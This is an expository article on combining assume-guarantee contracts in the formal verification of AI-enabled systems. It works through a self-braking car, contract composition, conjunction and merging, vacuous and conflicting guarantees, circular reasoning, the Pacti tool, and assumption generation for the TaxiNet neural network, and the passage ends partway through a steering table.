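# Combining formal guarantees for AI systems when their assumptions conflict

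## What a formal guarantee assumes, and why guarantees are combined

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets a precise statement of what it should do. Such a proof always depends on assumptions, for example that the sensors have the accuracy listed on their data sheet, that the inputs stay within some range, or that the arithmetic on the chip matches the arithmetic in the proof. Any sizeable AI system has many parts, and engineers who want assurance about the whole system usually have several proofs, each with its own assumptions, plus test results for the parts where nothing could be proved. Different people wrote these assumptions for different purposes, so the assumptions may conflict.

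*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the usual verification procedure. A verifier takes a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ, the specification. It checks whether S satisfies Φ in E and returns yes or no. If the result is no, it typically also returns a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates Φ.

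A yes is a proof that covers every behaviour the two models allow, including those that no one thought of. A test drive of 10,000 km shows only what a car did on those 10,000 km. Engineers often deliberately include more behaviours in E than the world can produce. The proof then still holds for the real ones, but the check can raise some false alarms about situations that could never occur.

A formal guarantee concerns a model. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, says that a proof depends on a property, a model, assumptions, abstractions, and a match between the formal object and the system in use. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) says that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that systems with that label can still have bugs. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report with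 11 case studies, gives an example of a poor match. Researchers analysed an existing system for grasping debris with a spacecraft's robotic arm. They formalised its 20 requirements, then checked the system with a program verifier and runtime monitors. Requirements that looked satisfactory in simulation ran into hardware limits on a physical testbed.

### A car that brakes by itself

Consider a car with automatic braking and two components. The perception component takes camera images and estimates the distance to whatever is ahead. The controller takes that estimate and decides how hard to brake. Write d for the true distance, d̂ for the estimate and v for visibility. Suppose the engineers have established one statement about each component:

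- Perception: if v ≥ 50 m, then |d̂ − d| ≤ 2 m.
- Controller: if |d̂ − d| ≤ 3 m, then d ≥ 5 m at all times.

In an if-then statement about a component, the part after "if" is an **assumption**, a condition on the environment, the data, the model or other components. If the condition fails, the statement gives no assurance. The part after "then" is a **guarantee**, a property the component has whenever its assumptions hold. The pair (A, G) of assumptions and guarantees is a **contract**.

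When visibility is at least 50 m, the perception component's distance error is at most 2 m. This is within the 3 m the controller assumes, so the car keeps its 5 m gap. The combined guarantee doesn't need to assume a limit on the distance error, because the perception component guarantees one, but it still assumes 50 m of visibility, because no component controls the fog. In this method, called **assume-guarantee reasoning**, engineers verify each component separately under assumptions, then show that the other components or the environment meet those assumptions.

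Because of the spare metre between 2 and 3, a cheaper camera with an error of up to 2.5 m could go into the car without anyone having to revisit the controller's proof. The proof would have to be revisited for a camera with an error of up to 3.5 m.

In fog with 40 m of visibility, the error might be 1 m or 20 m. Neither would break the perception component's contract, because the contract doesn't apply in those conditions. The car may well keep its gap anyway, but nobody has proved that it will. The contract's wording also doesn't cover a pedestrian whom the camera misses altogether. In that case there is no distance estimate, so whoever writes the contract must decide whether the miss counts as an error of more than 2 m.

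### Why engineers rarely verify an AI system in one piece

The number of possible states is the oldest obstacle to the simpler approach of proving the 5 m gap for the whole car at once, without contracts. If each of ten components can be in 1,000 states, the car can be in up to 10³⁰ states. Even a single neural network makes the problem worse. In a common design, each artificial neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero, so 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns. In the worst case, an exact method has to work through an enormous number of them. Networks that interpret camera images have far more than 300 neurons.

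The network is also a black box. A programmer can annotate a loop with the reason it works, and a verifier can check that reason, but nobody can do this for a few million learned weights. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists black-box components and unpredictable physical environments among the main external obstacles to verification. Seshia and colleagues write that for a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and a model of the environment broad enough to be safe may produce so many false alarms that the result is useless.

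A guarantee also needs a specification, which can be hard to write for a learned component. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. No known formula over pixels picks out the humans, which is why engineers trained a network in the first place. Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system, such as keeping a minimum distance from any object, and accepting an approximate specification of the learned part. This is sensible, but anyone who has to work component by component still needs a condition on what perception passes to the controller. The 2 m bound is such a condition. It is easy to state but hard to prove, because visibility is a fact about the street and the network receives only an image. A proof would need a mathematical account of how streets become images, so in practice the 2 m figure is likely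 to come from tests.

A proof about a network applies to one particular set of weights, so it doesn't cover the network after retraining. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) says more generally that verification by hand is costly and that people must redo much of it when requirements change. Contracts reduce how much must be redone. After retraining, the engineers have to re-establish the perception contract, but the controller's proof still holds as long as the new network stays within 3 m.

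Writing proofs is taking less human labour, since AI systems now write them in bulk for ordinary software. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes one project that covered 123 open-source libraries. This automation helps most where someone can specify what to prove. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, therefore focuses on the infrastructure around AI models, such as rules on which resources a process may read or write. It acknowledges that verification can't eliminate all risks, but argues that securing the parts that can be formally defined still leaves an AI agent fewer ways to exploit the system. The resulting guarantee would again cover only one part of a larger system.

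### How assume-guarantee reasoning developed

Alan Turing suggested in 1949 that programmers attach assertions to a long routine, so that someone could check each one separately and the correctness of the whole would follow. Robert Floyd developed a method of this kind for flowcharts in 1967, and Tony Hoare turned it into a logic in 1969. A Hoare triple {P} C {Q} means that if P holds before program C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. The triples {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q} together imply {P} C₁; C₂ {Q}, where the middle condition R no longer appears, like the distance error in the car example.

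This works because C₁ has stopped by the time C₂ starts. But the components of a car run simultaneously, and one may change a shared variable while another is halfway through a calculation. In the early 1980s Cliff Jones dealt with this by giving each program two extra conditions. A rely condition limits the changes other programs may make, and a guarantee condition limits the changes the program itself makes. The proofs can be combined if each program's guarantee condition allows only changes that the other programs' rely conditions allow. Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy developed a similar method in 1981 for processes that exchange messages.

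Simultaneous components can also depend on each other in a circle. Suppose the 2 m bound also requires the car to travel below 30 m/s, and the controller keeps it below 30 m/s only while the distance error is at most 3 m. The circle is harmless if both conditions hold at the start and each component behaving correctly up to one moment ensures that the other behaves correctly at the next. Both conditions then hold at every later moment by induction. But this argument works only for properties of the form "nothing bad ever happens". Suppose two programs are each guaranteed to eventually send a message if the other does. Both guarantees hold even if neither program ever sends one.

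In the 1980s, Bertrand Meyer brought the word "contract" into everyday programming to describe the conditions that a routine and its callers must each meet. Researchers on embedded systems later extended the idea to whole designs and called it contract-based design. It suits cars and aircraft, where a manufacturer has to make parts from separate suppliers work together. The theory treats each pair (A, G) of assumptions and guarantees as a mathematical object and defines operations for combining these pairs.

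In a paper whose first version dates from July 2016, Seshia and colleagues extended this programme to AI under the name "verified AI". They wanted designers to extract the assumptions under which a system meets its specification, in a form that the system can check while it runs. Ideally these would be the weakest assumptions that suffice, but designers may have to accept stronger ones because a program must check them quickly and a human operator may have to understand them. They also observed that theories of compositional design existed for digital circuits and embedded systems but not yet for AI systems.

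In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, pairing AI systems with a model of the world, a formal safety specification and a verifier. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critical reply, argues that guarantees about AI in the physical world will at best concern rough approximations of its behaviour over short periods. That seems right about a 5 m gap, which depends on tyres and wet leaves, but the objection is much weaker for a guarantee that an agent cannot write to a certain directory.

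### Three meanings of "layering"

Engineers often say that a system with several guarantees has "layers of protection." This phrase covers at least three arrangements, each of which adds assurance for a different reason.

In the braking car, the guarantees concern different components. The perception contract covers the cameras and the controller's contract covers braking, so together they cover the process from detecting obstacles in fog to keeping the gap. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes an underwater vehicle that uses this pattern. The vehicle follows a pipe or cable using sonar, and its developers verified the neural networks that label the sonar data as well as aspects of the closed loop of sensing and steering. If one component's contract is missing, the other contracts do not cover that component.

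Guarantees may also concern different properties of one component. The developers of the perception network might show that small changes to an image barely change its output, that nobody can recover individual training photographs from it, and that it detects pedestrians of every skin colour about equally well. Each result rules out a different kind of harm. None makes the others more likely to be true, and because all three constrain the same weights, achieving one may make another harder.

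Several arguments may also support the same property, in which case each is called an **argument leg**. In another of the workshop's cases, a robot and a person assemble a table together. The robot should hand over a table leg only when the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure are right, and the researchers examined this handover with both formal verification and simulation-based testing. A second argument leg is useful because the first may contain a mistake or rest on a condition that is false. If both rest on the same condition, the second gives no protection when that condition fails.

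### Shared, false and conflicting assumptions

An assumption can be false. If fog reduces visibility to 40 m, the perception guarantee no longer holds. The controller's contract is still correct, but nothing now ensures that its assumption is true, so the combined claim about the gap no longer holds either. A person or an instrument has to check the weather, because checking the logic cannot reveal that the assumption is false.

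A **shared assumption** is one that several guarantees depend on. Suppose both proofs also require an accurate clock, because the perception component timestamps each distance estimate and the controller uses those times to calculate how fast the gap is closing. Sharing a clock does no harm while the clock is accurate. If it drifts, both guarantees stop applying, even though they looked like two separate pieces of evidence. When the car approaches a stationary object at 20 m/s, a timing error of 0.1 s shifts the distance by 2 m. Added to the 2 m error that the perception contract already allows, this makes 4 m, which exceeds the 3 m that the controller's proof tolerates.

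**Conflicting assumptions** cannot all be true of the same system at the same time. Suppose the proof of the 5 m gap also requires that a full brake command slow the car by at least 8 m/s². Another team proves that a car following at the legal distance will never run into this one from behind, assuming that no brake command slows it by more than 3 m/s². Both proofs are correct, but the brakes can't satisfy both assumptions. At 20 m/s the car needs 25 m to stop with the stronger braking and about 67 m with the weaker, which is further than a driver or camera can see at the minimum visibility of 50 m. The statement "if both assumptions hold, the car hits nothing and nothing hits it" is still true, but only because its condition can never be met. Logicians call such a statement vacuous, and a **vacuous guarantee** gives the people in the car no protection.

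When two assumptions conflict, at least one of them is false of every car the firm could build, so an engineer can find the conflict by comparing the two before anyone drives. But the two teams may never have shared their assumptions with each other. Ordinary driving may not expose the problem either, because gentle braking doesn't show what a full brake command does.

Some conflicts between assumptions are harmless. Suppose the car also has a radar, with a contract that bounds the distance error when visibility is below 50 m. The camera's and radar's assumptions can never both be true, but the two contracts together cover more kinds of weather than either does alone. The conflict is harmless because the engineers need only one of these contracts at any moment, whereas the claim about collisions in front and behind needs both of its contracts at once.

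## The rules for combining contracts, and what conflicting assumptions do to the result

In the braking car, it is easy to see that the two contracts fit together, because 2 m is less than 3 m. A real car has far more contracts, from many suppliers, so engineers want rules that a program can apply. The standard rules treat a contract as a pair of sets. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) starts from the set of all conceivable behaviours. A behaviour is a complete record of the variables that matter, such as the visibility, the distance error and the true distance at every moment of one drive. A property is a set of behaviours, for example all the drives on which the car keeps its 5 m gap. A component is also a set of behaviours, the ones it can display.

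In a contract (A, G), A and G are properties. A component M implements the contract if every behaviour of M that lies in A also lies in G, or in symbols M ∩ A ⊆ G.

This definition ignores everything outside A, so two differently worded contracts can have the same implementations. For example, the perception contract has the same implementations whether it guarantees "e ≤ 2 m" or "e ≤ 2 m and v ≥ 50 m", where e is the distance error |d̂ − d|, because it already assumes v ≥ 50 m. The **canonical form** removes this ambiguity by adding ¬A, the set of all behaviours outside A, to the guarantee, so G becomes G ∪ ¬A. The perception contract's canonical guarantee is "e ≤ 2 m or v < 50 m", which is equivalent to "if v ≥ 50 m, then e ≤ 2 m". All the formulas below require contracts in this form.

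**Refinement** replaces a contract with a stronger one. The contract (A₁, G₁) refines (A₂, G₂) if A₂ ⊆ A₁ and G₁ ⊆ G₂, so it assumes no more and guarantees no less. A perception contract with an error of at most 1.5 m whenever v ≥ 40 m refines the original one. A contract with an error of at most 1 m whenever v ≥ 60 m does not, because it gives no guarantee at v = 55 m. As Incer and colleagues point out, composition preserves refinement. If a supplier delivers a stronger contract than the car maker ordered, the contract for the whole car becomes stronger or stays the same, so nobody has to repeat the analysis.

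### Composition

**Composition** gives the contract of a system built from several connected components:

C₁ ∥ C₂ = ((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂)

The combined system has both components' guarantees. Its environment has to meet both assumptions, except in behaviours where one of the components breaks its own guarantee. Such behaviours never occur if both components are correct, so the combined assumption can safely include them, and including them allows one component's guarantee to satisfy the other's assumption. The idea goes back to Abadi and Lamport (1993), who observed in *Composing Specifications* that a component's environment consists of the outside world and all the other components.

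For the car, the composed guarantee is "(e ≤ 2 m or v < 50 m) and (d ≥ 5 m or e > 3 m)". The composed assumption is "v ≥ 50 m and e ≤ 3 m, or a component has broken its guarantee". Both still contain e, which nobody outside the car can observe. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) gives a rule for removing such an internal variable. The new assumption allows a behaviour only if the old assumption allows it for every value of the variable, and the new guarantee allows a behaviour if the old guarantee allows it for at least one value.

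Suppose v ≥ 50 m. If e ≤ 3 m, both assumptions hold. If e > 3 m, the perception component has broken its guarantee and the exception applies. The assumption therefore holds for every value of e, so it reduces to v ≥ 50 m. The guarantee then requires e ≤ 2 m, which rules out e > 3 m, so d ≥ 5 m must hold. This is the same contract as in the informal argument, that the car keeps its 5 m gap if visibility is at least 50 m.

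Suppose the controller instead tolerates an error of only 1 m. On a clear day the error might be 1.5 m, which is within the perception component's guarantee of 2 m but violates the controller's assumption. Neither component has broken a guarantee, so the exception doesn't apply. This can happen at any visibility, so no condition on visibility works for every value of e, and the assumption reduces to the empty set. The formula still returns a contract, but it can't be used in any environment. The car might still keep its gap on most days, since the real error may usually be below 1 m.

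Engineers could repair this with a more detailed perception contract. For example, it could bound the error by 4 − v/25 metres for visibilities v between 50 m and 90 m. This bound is 2 m at a visibility of 50 m and at most 1 m from 75 m upward, so the composed contract gives the car a guarantee again, but only for visibilities from 75 m to 90 m.

### Conjunction and merging

A single component often has several contracts, written by different people. There are two ways to combine them, and they differ in what happens when only one of the assumptions holds. **Conjunction** keeps each contract in force wherever its own assumption holds:

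C₁ ∧ C₂ = (A₁ ∪ A₂, G₁ ∩ G₂)

The environment has to meet at least one of the assumptions. Because the guarantees are in canonical form, each one applies only when its own assumption is true.

This is useful for the camera and the radar, which can be treated as one sensing unit with two contracts: e ≤ 2 m when v ≥ 50 m, and e ≤ 3 m when v < 50 m. Their conjunction covers all weather, because one of the two assumptions is always true. The conjunction composed with the original controller, which tolerates 3 m, guarantees the 5 m gap at any visibility.

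The wording matters because each behaviour is a whole drive. If the first contract assumes v ≥ 50 m throughout the drive and the second assumes v < 50 m throughout, a drive that enters a fog bank halfway home satisfies neither assumption, so the union of the two sets leaves out an ordinary drive. To avoid this, the engineers have to write both contracts about each moment separately.

**Merging** requires both guarantees, but only where both assumptions hold:

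C₁ • C₂ = (A₁ ∩ A₂, (G₁ ∩ G₂) ∪ ¬(A₁ ∩ A₂))

Incer and colleagues give the example of an integrated circuit, where one team specifies what the circuit computes and another specifies its timing. In the car, the second perception contract might state that each distance estimate arrives within 0.1 s as long as the chip stays below 80 °C. The merged contract guarantees an accurate estimate within 0.1 s when the weather is clear and the chip is below 80 °C. If the chip overheats on a clear day, the merged contract requires nothing, but the conjunction still requires an error of at most 2 m.

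Conjunction always refines merging, so any component that satisfies the conjunction also satisfies the merged contract. In *Pacti*, a paper about a software tool of that name, Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023) recommend conjunction for requirements that need not hold simultaneously and merging for those that must. This is good advice, but engineers have to know which kind of requirement they have, and nothing in the formulas shows when they have chosen the wrong operation.

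### Two assumptions about friction

Suppose two teams write contracts for the same brakes. Let μ be the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, which is around 0.8 on dry asphalt and 0.2 on packed snow. The first team shows that if μ ≥ 0.6, the car brakes from 20 m/s to a stop within 35 m. The second shows that if μ ≤ 0.4, the wheels never lock. Each contract is reasonable, and a single set of brakes could satisfy both.

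Merging the two contracts requires a road with friction of at least 0.6 and at most 0.4. No such road exists, so the merged assumption is the empty set. The merged guarantee includes every behaviour outside the assumption, which here means every behaviour. The guarantee is therefore vacuous, and any component implements the contract, even a disconnected brake pedal. *Composition and Merging of Assume-Guarantee Contracts Are Tensor Products* (Incer, 2024) places this contract at the top of the refinement order, which means that every other contract refines it and it is the weakest contract possible.

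The problem is harder to see once the merged contract becomes part of a larger system. By the formula for composition, composing it with a controller contract (A, G) gives the assumption ¬G, which contains exactly the behaviours in which the controller breaks its own guarantee. This set usually isn't empty, so the composed contract has an assumption that could in principle be satisfied and a guarantee that looks sensible, even though a correct controller could not use the contract in any environment.

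Conjunction gives a much more useful result with the same two contracts. On dry asphalt the car stops within 35 m, and on snow the wheels never lock. When friction is between 0.4 and 0.6, the conjunction guarantees nothing, because neither assumption holds. A wet road can easily have a friction of 0.5. A reader who looks only at the guarantees will miss this gap, since both are still in the contract. The teams could close it by extending one of the contracts or writing a third for that range.

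Conjunction can't resolve every conflict between assumptions. For example, one of the two proofs assumed full braking of at least 8 m/s², and the other assumed at most 3 m/s². Their conjunction guarantees only the gap in front when the brakes are strong, and only protection from behind when they are weak.

### Guarantees that nobody can keep together

Guarantees can conflict as well. Let b be the deceleration the controller commands when braking. One contract requires b ≥ 6 m/s² when an obstacle is ahead, and another requires b ≤ 3 m/s² when a car is close behind. Either is easy to satisfy alone, but their conjunction is impossible to satisfy when there is both an obstacle ahead and a car close behind, because no value of b meets both bounds.

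Conflicting guarantees cause the opposite problem to conflicting assumptions. Every component complied with the merged friction contract, but no component that has to cope with ordinary traffic can comply here.

Checking that a contract's assumption and guarantee sets are non-empty doesn't detect this conflict. *High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts* (Nuzzo, 2024), a conference poster, defines a contract as compatible if its assumption set is non-empty and consistent if its guarantee set is non-empty. The conjunction of the braking contracts passes both tests. Its assumption set contains every drive with an obstacle ahead or a car close behind. Its guarantee set contains, for example, a drive with an obstacle ahead, nobody behind and a deceleration of 7 m/s². One such drive is enough to pass the consistency test, but the controller has no influence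 over whether another driver is tailgating.

Benveniste and colleagues use stricter definitions that take account of who controls what:

- A contract is **consistent** if, for every possible history of inputs, the guarantee set contains a behaviour with those inputs.
- A contract is **compatible** if, for every possible history of the component's outputs, the assumption set contains a behaviour with those outputs.

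The braking contract is inconsistent by this definition, because no acceptable behaviour has an obstacle ahead and a car close behind at the same moment. Benveniste and colleagues describe this pattern, in which two contracts each have legal responses to an input but none in common. The merged friction contract is consistent, since it allows any behaviour, but incompatible, since no environment meets its assumption.

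The stricter definition also rules out the controller that tolerates only 1 m of error. While e remains in that composed contract, the assumption set contains many behaviours, such as a clear day with an error of 0.5 m, so the contract passes the simple compatibility test. But the perception component's contract allows an error of 1.5 m, and no behaviour in the assumption set has that output.

Merging the contracts instead of conjoining them makes the braking conflict worse. Merging drops both requirements when only one of the assumptions holds, so the car no longer has to brake hard for an obstacle when no car is close behind. The merged contract applies only when there is an obstacle ahead and a car close behind, which is the one case where the car cannot meet both requirements. The engineers could instead add the assumption that this case never occurs, which would make the contract consistent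 but useless in a traffic jam, where the case does occur.

A better repair is to rank the requirements, for instance by limiting braking to 3 m/s² only when nothing is ahead. This accepts a higher risk of being hit from behind to lower the risk of hitting a pedestrian. Designers can use the formulas to find out that they face such a choice, but they have to decide for themselves which risk to accept. Conflicts of this kind also arise at runtime between safety functions that separate teams developed.

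### What a realisability check adds

Some contracts are consistent even by the strict definition, although no component could implement them. Suppose a contract requires the brake lights to come on one second before an obstacle appears and to stay off at all other times. For every possible history of obstacles there is a matching history of brake lights, so the contract is consistent, but a component would have to respond to each obstacle one second before it appears.

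To exclude such contracts, Abadi and Lamport describe a game between the system and its environment. The environment chooses the starting state and moves first, then the two sides take turns adding steps to the behaviour. The system wins if the resulting behaviour satisfies the specification. A specification is **realisable** if the system has a strategy that wins whatever the environment does. The strategy may use the full history so far, but not later steps. The environment can always win the brake light game by waiting to see whether the lights come on, and putting an obstacle on the road one second later only if they stayed off.

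A realisability check therefore shows that a component could produce acceptable behaviours one step at a time, even against the worst possible inputs, and not only that such behaviours exist. If the check finds a winning strategy, that strategy is also a design for the component. The check takes more computation than testing for existence alone, because solving a game over unlimited time is much harder than finding one element of a set.

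The game also shows the difference between assuming something about the environment and requiring it. In Abadi and Lamport's keyboard example, a specification that requires the user never to press two keys at once is unrealisable, because the keyboard can't control what the user presses. If the specification only assumes this, it is realisable, because the keyboard wins automatically if the user presses two keys at once.

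For the same reason, a realisability check can't detect vacuous guarantees. Any strategy realises the merged friction contract, because the environment always breaks the assumption. Engineers who want to exclude both kinds of conflict need to check separately that some component can keep the guarantee and that some environment can meet the assumption. Neither check measures how often the real world will meet the assumption, which requires a probabilistic estimate.

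### Contracts that depend on each other in a circle

Dependence between components can also run both ways, as it did between the car's speed and its distance error. Suppose component C guarantees P as long as Q holds, and component D guarantees Q as long as P holds. *A Logical View of Composition* notes that it is unsound in general to conclude from these guarantees that both P and Q hold, and describes the reasoning as "obviously (and intriguingly) circular".

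The composition formula doesn't resolve the circularity. For these two contracts, it gives the guarantee "P and Q both hold, or neither does" and the assumption "at least one of them holds". This doesn't rule out P and Q failing together. Whether they can depends on how the failures could begin, which the contracts can describe only if they mention time.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) therefore uses a stricter reading of a contract, in which the guarantee must hold through step n + 1 if the assumption has held through step n. Their earlier paper used the plain form "the assumption implies the guarantee". Abadi and Lamport explain that the plain form also accepts behaviours in which the system breaks its guarantee before the environment breaks its assumption. A real system could never rely on this leeway, because it would have to predict the environment's mistake.

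The induction over time works because of the stricter reading. If P and Q have both held through step n, then C's assumption has held through step n, so P holds through step n + 1. By the same argument for D, Q also holds through step n + 1. So if both hold at step 0, they hold through every step. This is enough if P and Q are safety properties, meaning properties of the form "nothing bad ever happens", because any violation would have to occur at some particular step, and the induction has ruled out every step.

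The delay is essential because if C and D could both react within a single step, P and Q could fail together at step 5 without either component violating its contract, since each one's assumption would have failed too. With the delay, one component would have to fail first, while its own assumption still held, and its contract forbids that.

The argument fails for liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Abadi and Lamport show this with two tiny programs and two variables, c and d, both initially 0. The first program repeatedly copies d into c, and the second repeatedly copies c into d.

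For the safety property "always equals 0", the first program keeps c at 0 if d is always 0, and the second program keeps d at 0 if c is always 0. The circular conclusion that both variables always equal 0 is true.

Circular reasoning fails for the liveness property "eventually equals 1". If d eventually becomes 1 and stays there long enough for the first program to copy it, c eventually becomes 1 as well, and the same holds in the other direction. The circular conclusion would be that both variables eventually become 1, but the programs keep copying zeros to each other. Neither program breaks its contract at any step, because the 1 could still come later, so the induction has no violating step to rule out.

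A driverless car could get stuck in the same way. Suppose its perception component guarantees that it will eventually confirm a junction is clear if the car eventually creeps forward for a better view, and its controller guarantees that the car will eventually creep forward if the perception component eventually confirms the junction is clear. Both contracts hold if the car waits at the junction forever. Engineers can't avoid this problem by specifying only safety properties, because a system that does nothing satisfies any safety property, as Abadi and Lamport remark.

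The Composition Theorem in the 1995 paper allows guarantees to include liveness properties, but in practice the assumptions must be safety properties. Later rules by Tsay also permit liveness assumptions. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* reports that several established rules, although sound, can't prove certain true statements about two components running together, and that these are typically liveness properties.

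Combining even simple components such as queues can require an assumption about simultaneous changes. Abadi and Lamport connect two queues that hold N elements each and prove that together they behave like one queue of 2N + 1 elements, because the channel between them can hold one more. In their step-by-step model, the proof needs the assumption that the outputs of different components never change in the same step. This assumption comes from the way the model represents time, not from either queue's contract, and engineers still have to make sure that the hardware satisfies it.

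The induction fails in continuous time because there is no next step. Consider two quantities x and y that both start at 0. Let x grow at the rate √y and y at the rate √x. If either stays at 0, so does the other. But x = y = t²/4 also satisfies both equations, so the two quantities can leave 0 together. There is no first moment at which either is positive, so we can't attribute their departure from 0 to one of them moving first. This is possible because the square root has infinite slope at 0.

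Tan, Papachristodoulou and Dimarogonas (2023), in *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems*, rule out such cases with a smoothness condition on the equations. Circular reasoning is then sound for contracts that keep a system inside a given safe region. Neighbouring subsystems adjust their contracts until they are compatible, and no central program has to solve the whole problem. They test the method on a line of vehicles driving in formation. The smoothness condition is mild for engines and brakes, but it is one more assumption that the combined guarantee depends on.

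Contracts of this kind also make it easier to find proofs. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, look for inductive invariants, which are conditions that are true at the start and stay true after every possible step. An invariant for a whole distributed system can be very complicated, so they split the system into components, give each a contract and find a simpler invariant for each. Together, these form an invariant for the whole system. They applied the method to a protocol that the database company MongoDB uses to keep copies of its data in agreement. No existing automatic method could find an invariant for that protocol, but theirs found one with some human help.

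### What Pacti computes and what it cannot check

Several tools check whether one contract refines another. Pacti also uses existing contracts to compute compositions, mergers, and what a missing component would have to do. Incer and colleagues describe it as handling contracts whose assumptions and guarantees are lists of linear inequalities. It separates inputs from outputs, and assumptions may refer only to inputs.

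The paper gives a small example with two buffers in series. The first accepts an input i of at most 2 and guarantees an output o of at most i. The second accepts o only up to 1 and guarantees that its own output o′ is at most o. Pacti returns the contract "if i ≤ 1, then o′ ≤ i". It turns the second buffer's condition on the internal signal o into a condition on the input i, as the engineers did when they raised the minimum visibility to 75 m. The exact formula for composition would produce a longer contract that still contains o. Pacti is designed to return a slightly weaker one that people can read.

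The quotient operation finds the contract that a missing component must satisfy. In one case study, a self-driving car should stop at a crosswalk only if it detects a pedestrian. The contract for the whole car applies at distances d from 1 to 10 and requires the car to behave safely towards the pedestrian with a probability of at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d). The controller's existing contract guarantees that if the perception component detects a proportion p of pedestrians, and p is at least 0.6, the probability of safe behaviour is at least 1.58p − 0.622. From these two contracts, Pacti calculates that p must be at least 1.02 − 0.063d, and never below 0.6.

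At distance 1 this means detecting about 96% of pedestrians. At distance 10 the contract for the whole car requires a probability of only zero, so the 60% comes entirely from the controller's assumption. The calculation is correct and gives the team building the detector a concrete target, but whether that target is high enough depends on the numbers people entered. The controller's bound also comes from calculations over a sampled range of detection rates and has not been established outside that range.

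Pacti can merge the two friction contracts by putting "μ ≥ 0.6" and "μ ≤ 0.4" on the same list of inequalities. No value of μ satisfies both, so the merged contract is vacuous, and a standard solver for linear inequalities can detect that the list has no solution. Conjunction needs "μ ≥ 0.6 or μ ≤ 0.4", which Pacti's lists cannot express because every inequality on a list must hold. The paper gives no algorithm for conjunction.

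Conflicting guarantees are harder to detect. Let x be 1 if an obstacle is ahead and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 if a car is close behind and 0 otherwise. If the brakes can't exceed 10 m/s², the two braking requirements become b ≥ 6x and b ≤ 10 − 7y. The combined list has many solutions, so a solver finds nothing wrong with it, but it has none when x = 1 and y = 1, because b would have to be at least 6 and at most 3. A tool would have to check every combination of inputs to find this conflict, and the procedures in the paper include no such realisability check.

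Pacti also rejects the composition of two components that feed signals to each other if their assumptions depend on those signals. This restriction applies to the circular dependency between the car's speed and its distance error. Rejecting the composition is safer than returning a contract that might be false, but engineers then have to do the induction over time by other means.

Finally, Pacti works only with contracts and doesn't check them against the components. It can calculate with "e ≤ 2 m whenever v ≥ 50 m" even if the camera and the neural network behind it don't satisfy that statement, so someone has to establish separately that they do.

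## Finding what must be assumed about a neural network

Before engineers can check a neural network that processes camera images against a contract, they have to write the contract. This is difficult because no one knows how to express "recognises the runway" or "is a human" as a formula over pixels. Listing the images is also infeasible, since a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256^1,800,000 different values, as Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) point out in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*.

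Their white paper started from the network's inputs. It grouped training examples with the same label into clusters, then used a verifier to show that the network gives the same label everywhere within some distance of a cluster's centre. For a system that advises drones on avoiding collisions, this gave proofs for 177 regions. In 125 of them the advice could not change at all, and in the other 52 it could not change to one particular wrong answer. The system's networks had only five inputs each, far fewer than a camera image has. The proofs cover only inputs inside the regions, and it remained unclear how constant advice near a few hundred points makes a drone safe.

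### Working backwards from the safety property

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) took the network out of the system and calculated which network outputs the remaining components could tolerate.

Suppose the braking car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary object and brakes fully, at 8 m/s², once the estimated distance drops to 33 m. Stopping takes 25 m, so to keep its 5 m gap the car must start braking at least 30 m away. The estimate therefore has to reach 33 m or less before the true distance drops below 30 m. Requiring an error of at most 3 m ensures this, but it also rules out harmless mistakes, such as an estimate that is 50 m too high when the object is 200 m away, or one that is 10 m too low and only makes the car stop early.

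The condition on the 33 m estimate is the **weakest assumption**. For a system M without its network and a safety property P, the weakest assumption is the condition A that a network N satisfies exactly when M and N together satisfy P. It is the weakest because it excludes no network that would keep the system safe.

The algorithm adapts one that Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer published in 2002 for ordinary software:

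1. Model the controller and the vehicle as a finite set of states with steps between them, and mark every violation of the safety property as an error. Let the network's estimate take any value at each step, however wrong.
2. Hide the steps that don't pass between the network and the rest of the system.
3. Work backwards from the errors. If the vehicle can go from a state into an error before the network's next estimate, that state also counts as an error, because the network can no longer prevent it.
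4. Group the states that the same visible sequence can lead to. If one state in a group is an error, the whole group is.
5. Delete the errors. The remaining states and steps form the assumption, which accepts exactly the sequences that keep the system safe.

The network never appears in this calculation, so it makes no difference whether it has a thousand parameters or a billion.

### An aircraft on a taxiway

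Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the algorithm to an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading. The industrial partner supplied two safety properties. The plane must stay within 8 m of the centre line, and it must never turn more than 35° away from it.

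The coarsest model has three positions and three headings. "Centre" means within 2.7 m of the line, and "straight" means within about 11.7° of its direction. The controller chooses a steering command from the network's estimate:

| Estimated position | Heading left | Heading straight | Heading right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of centre | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| Centre | turn right | go straight | turn left |
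| Right of centre | go straight | turn left | turn left |

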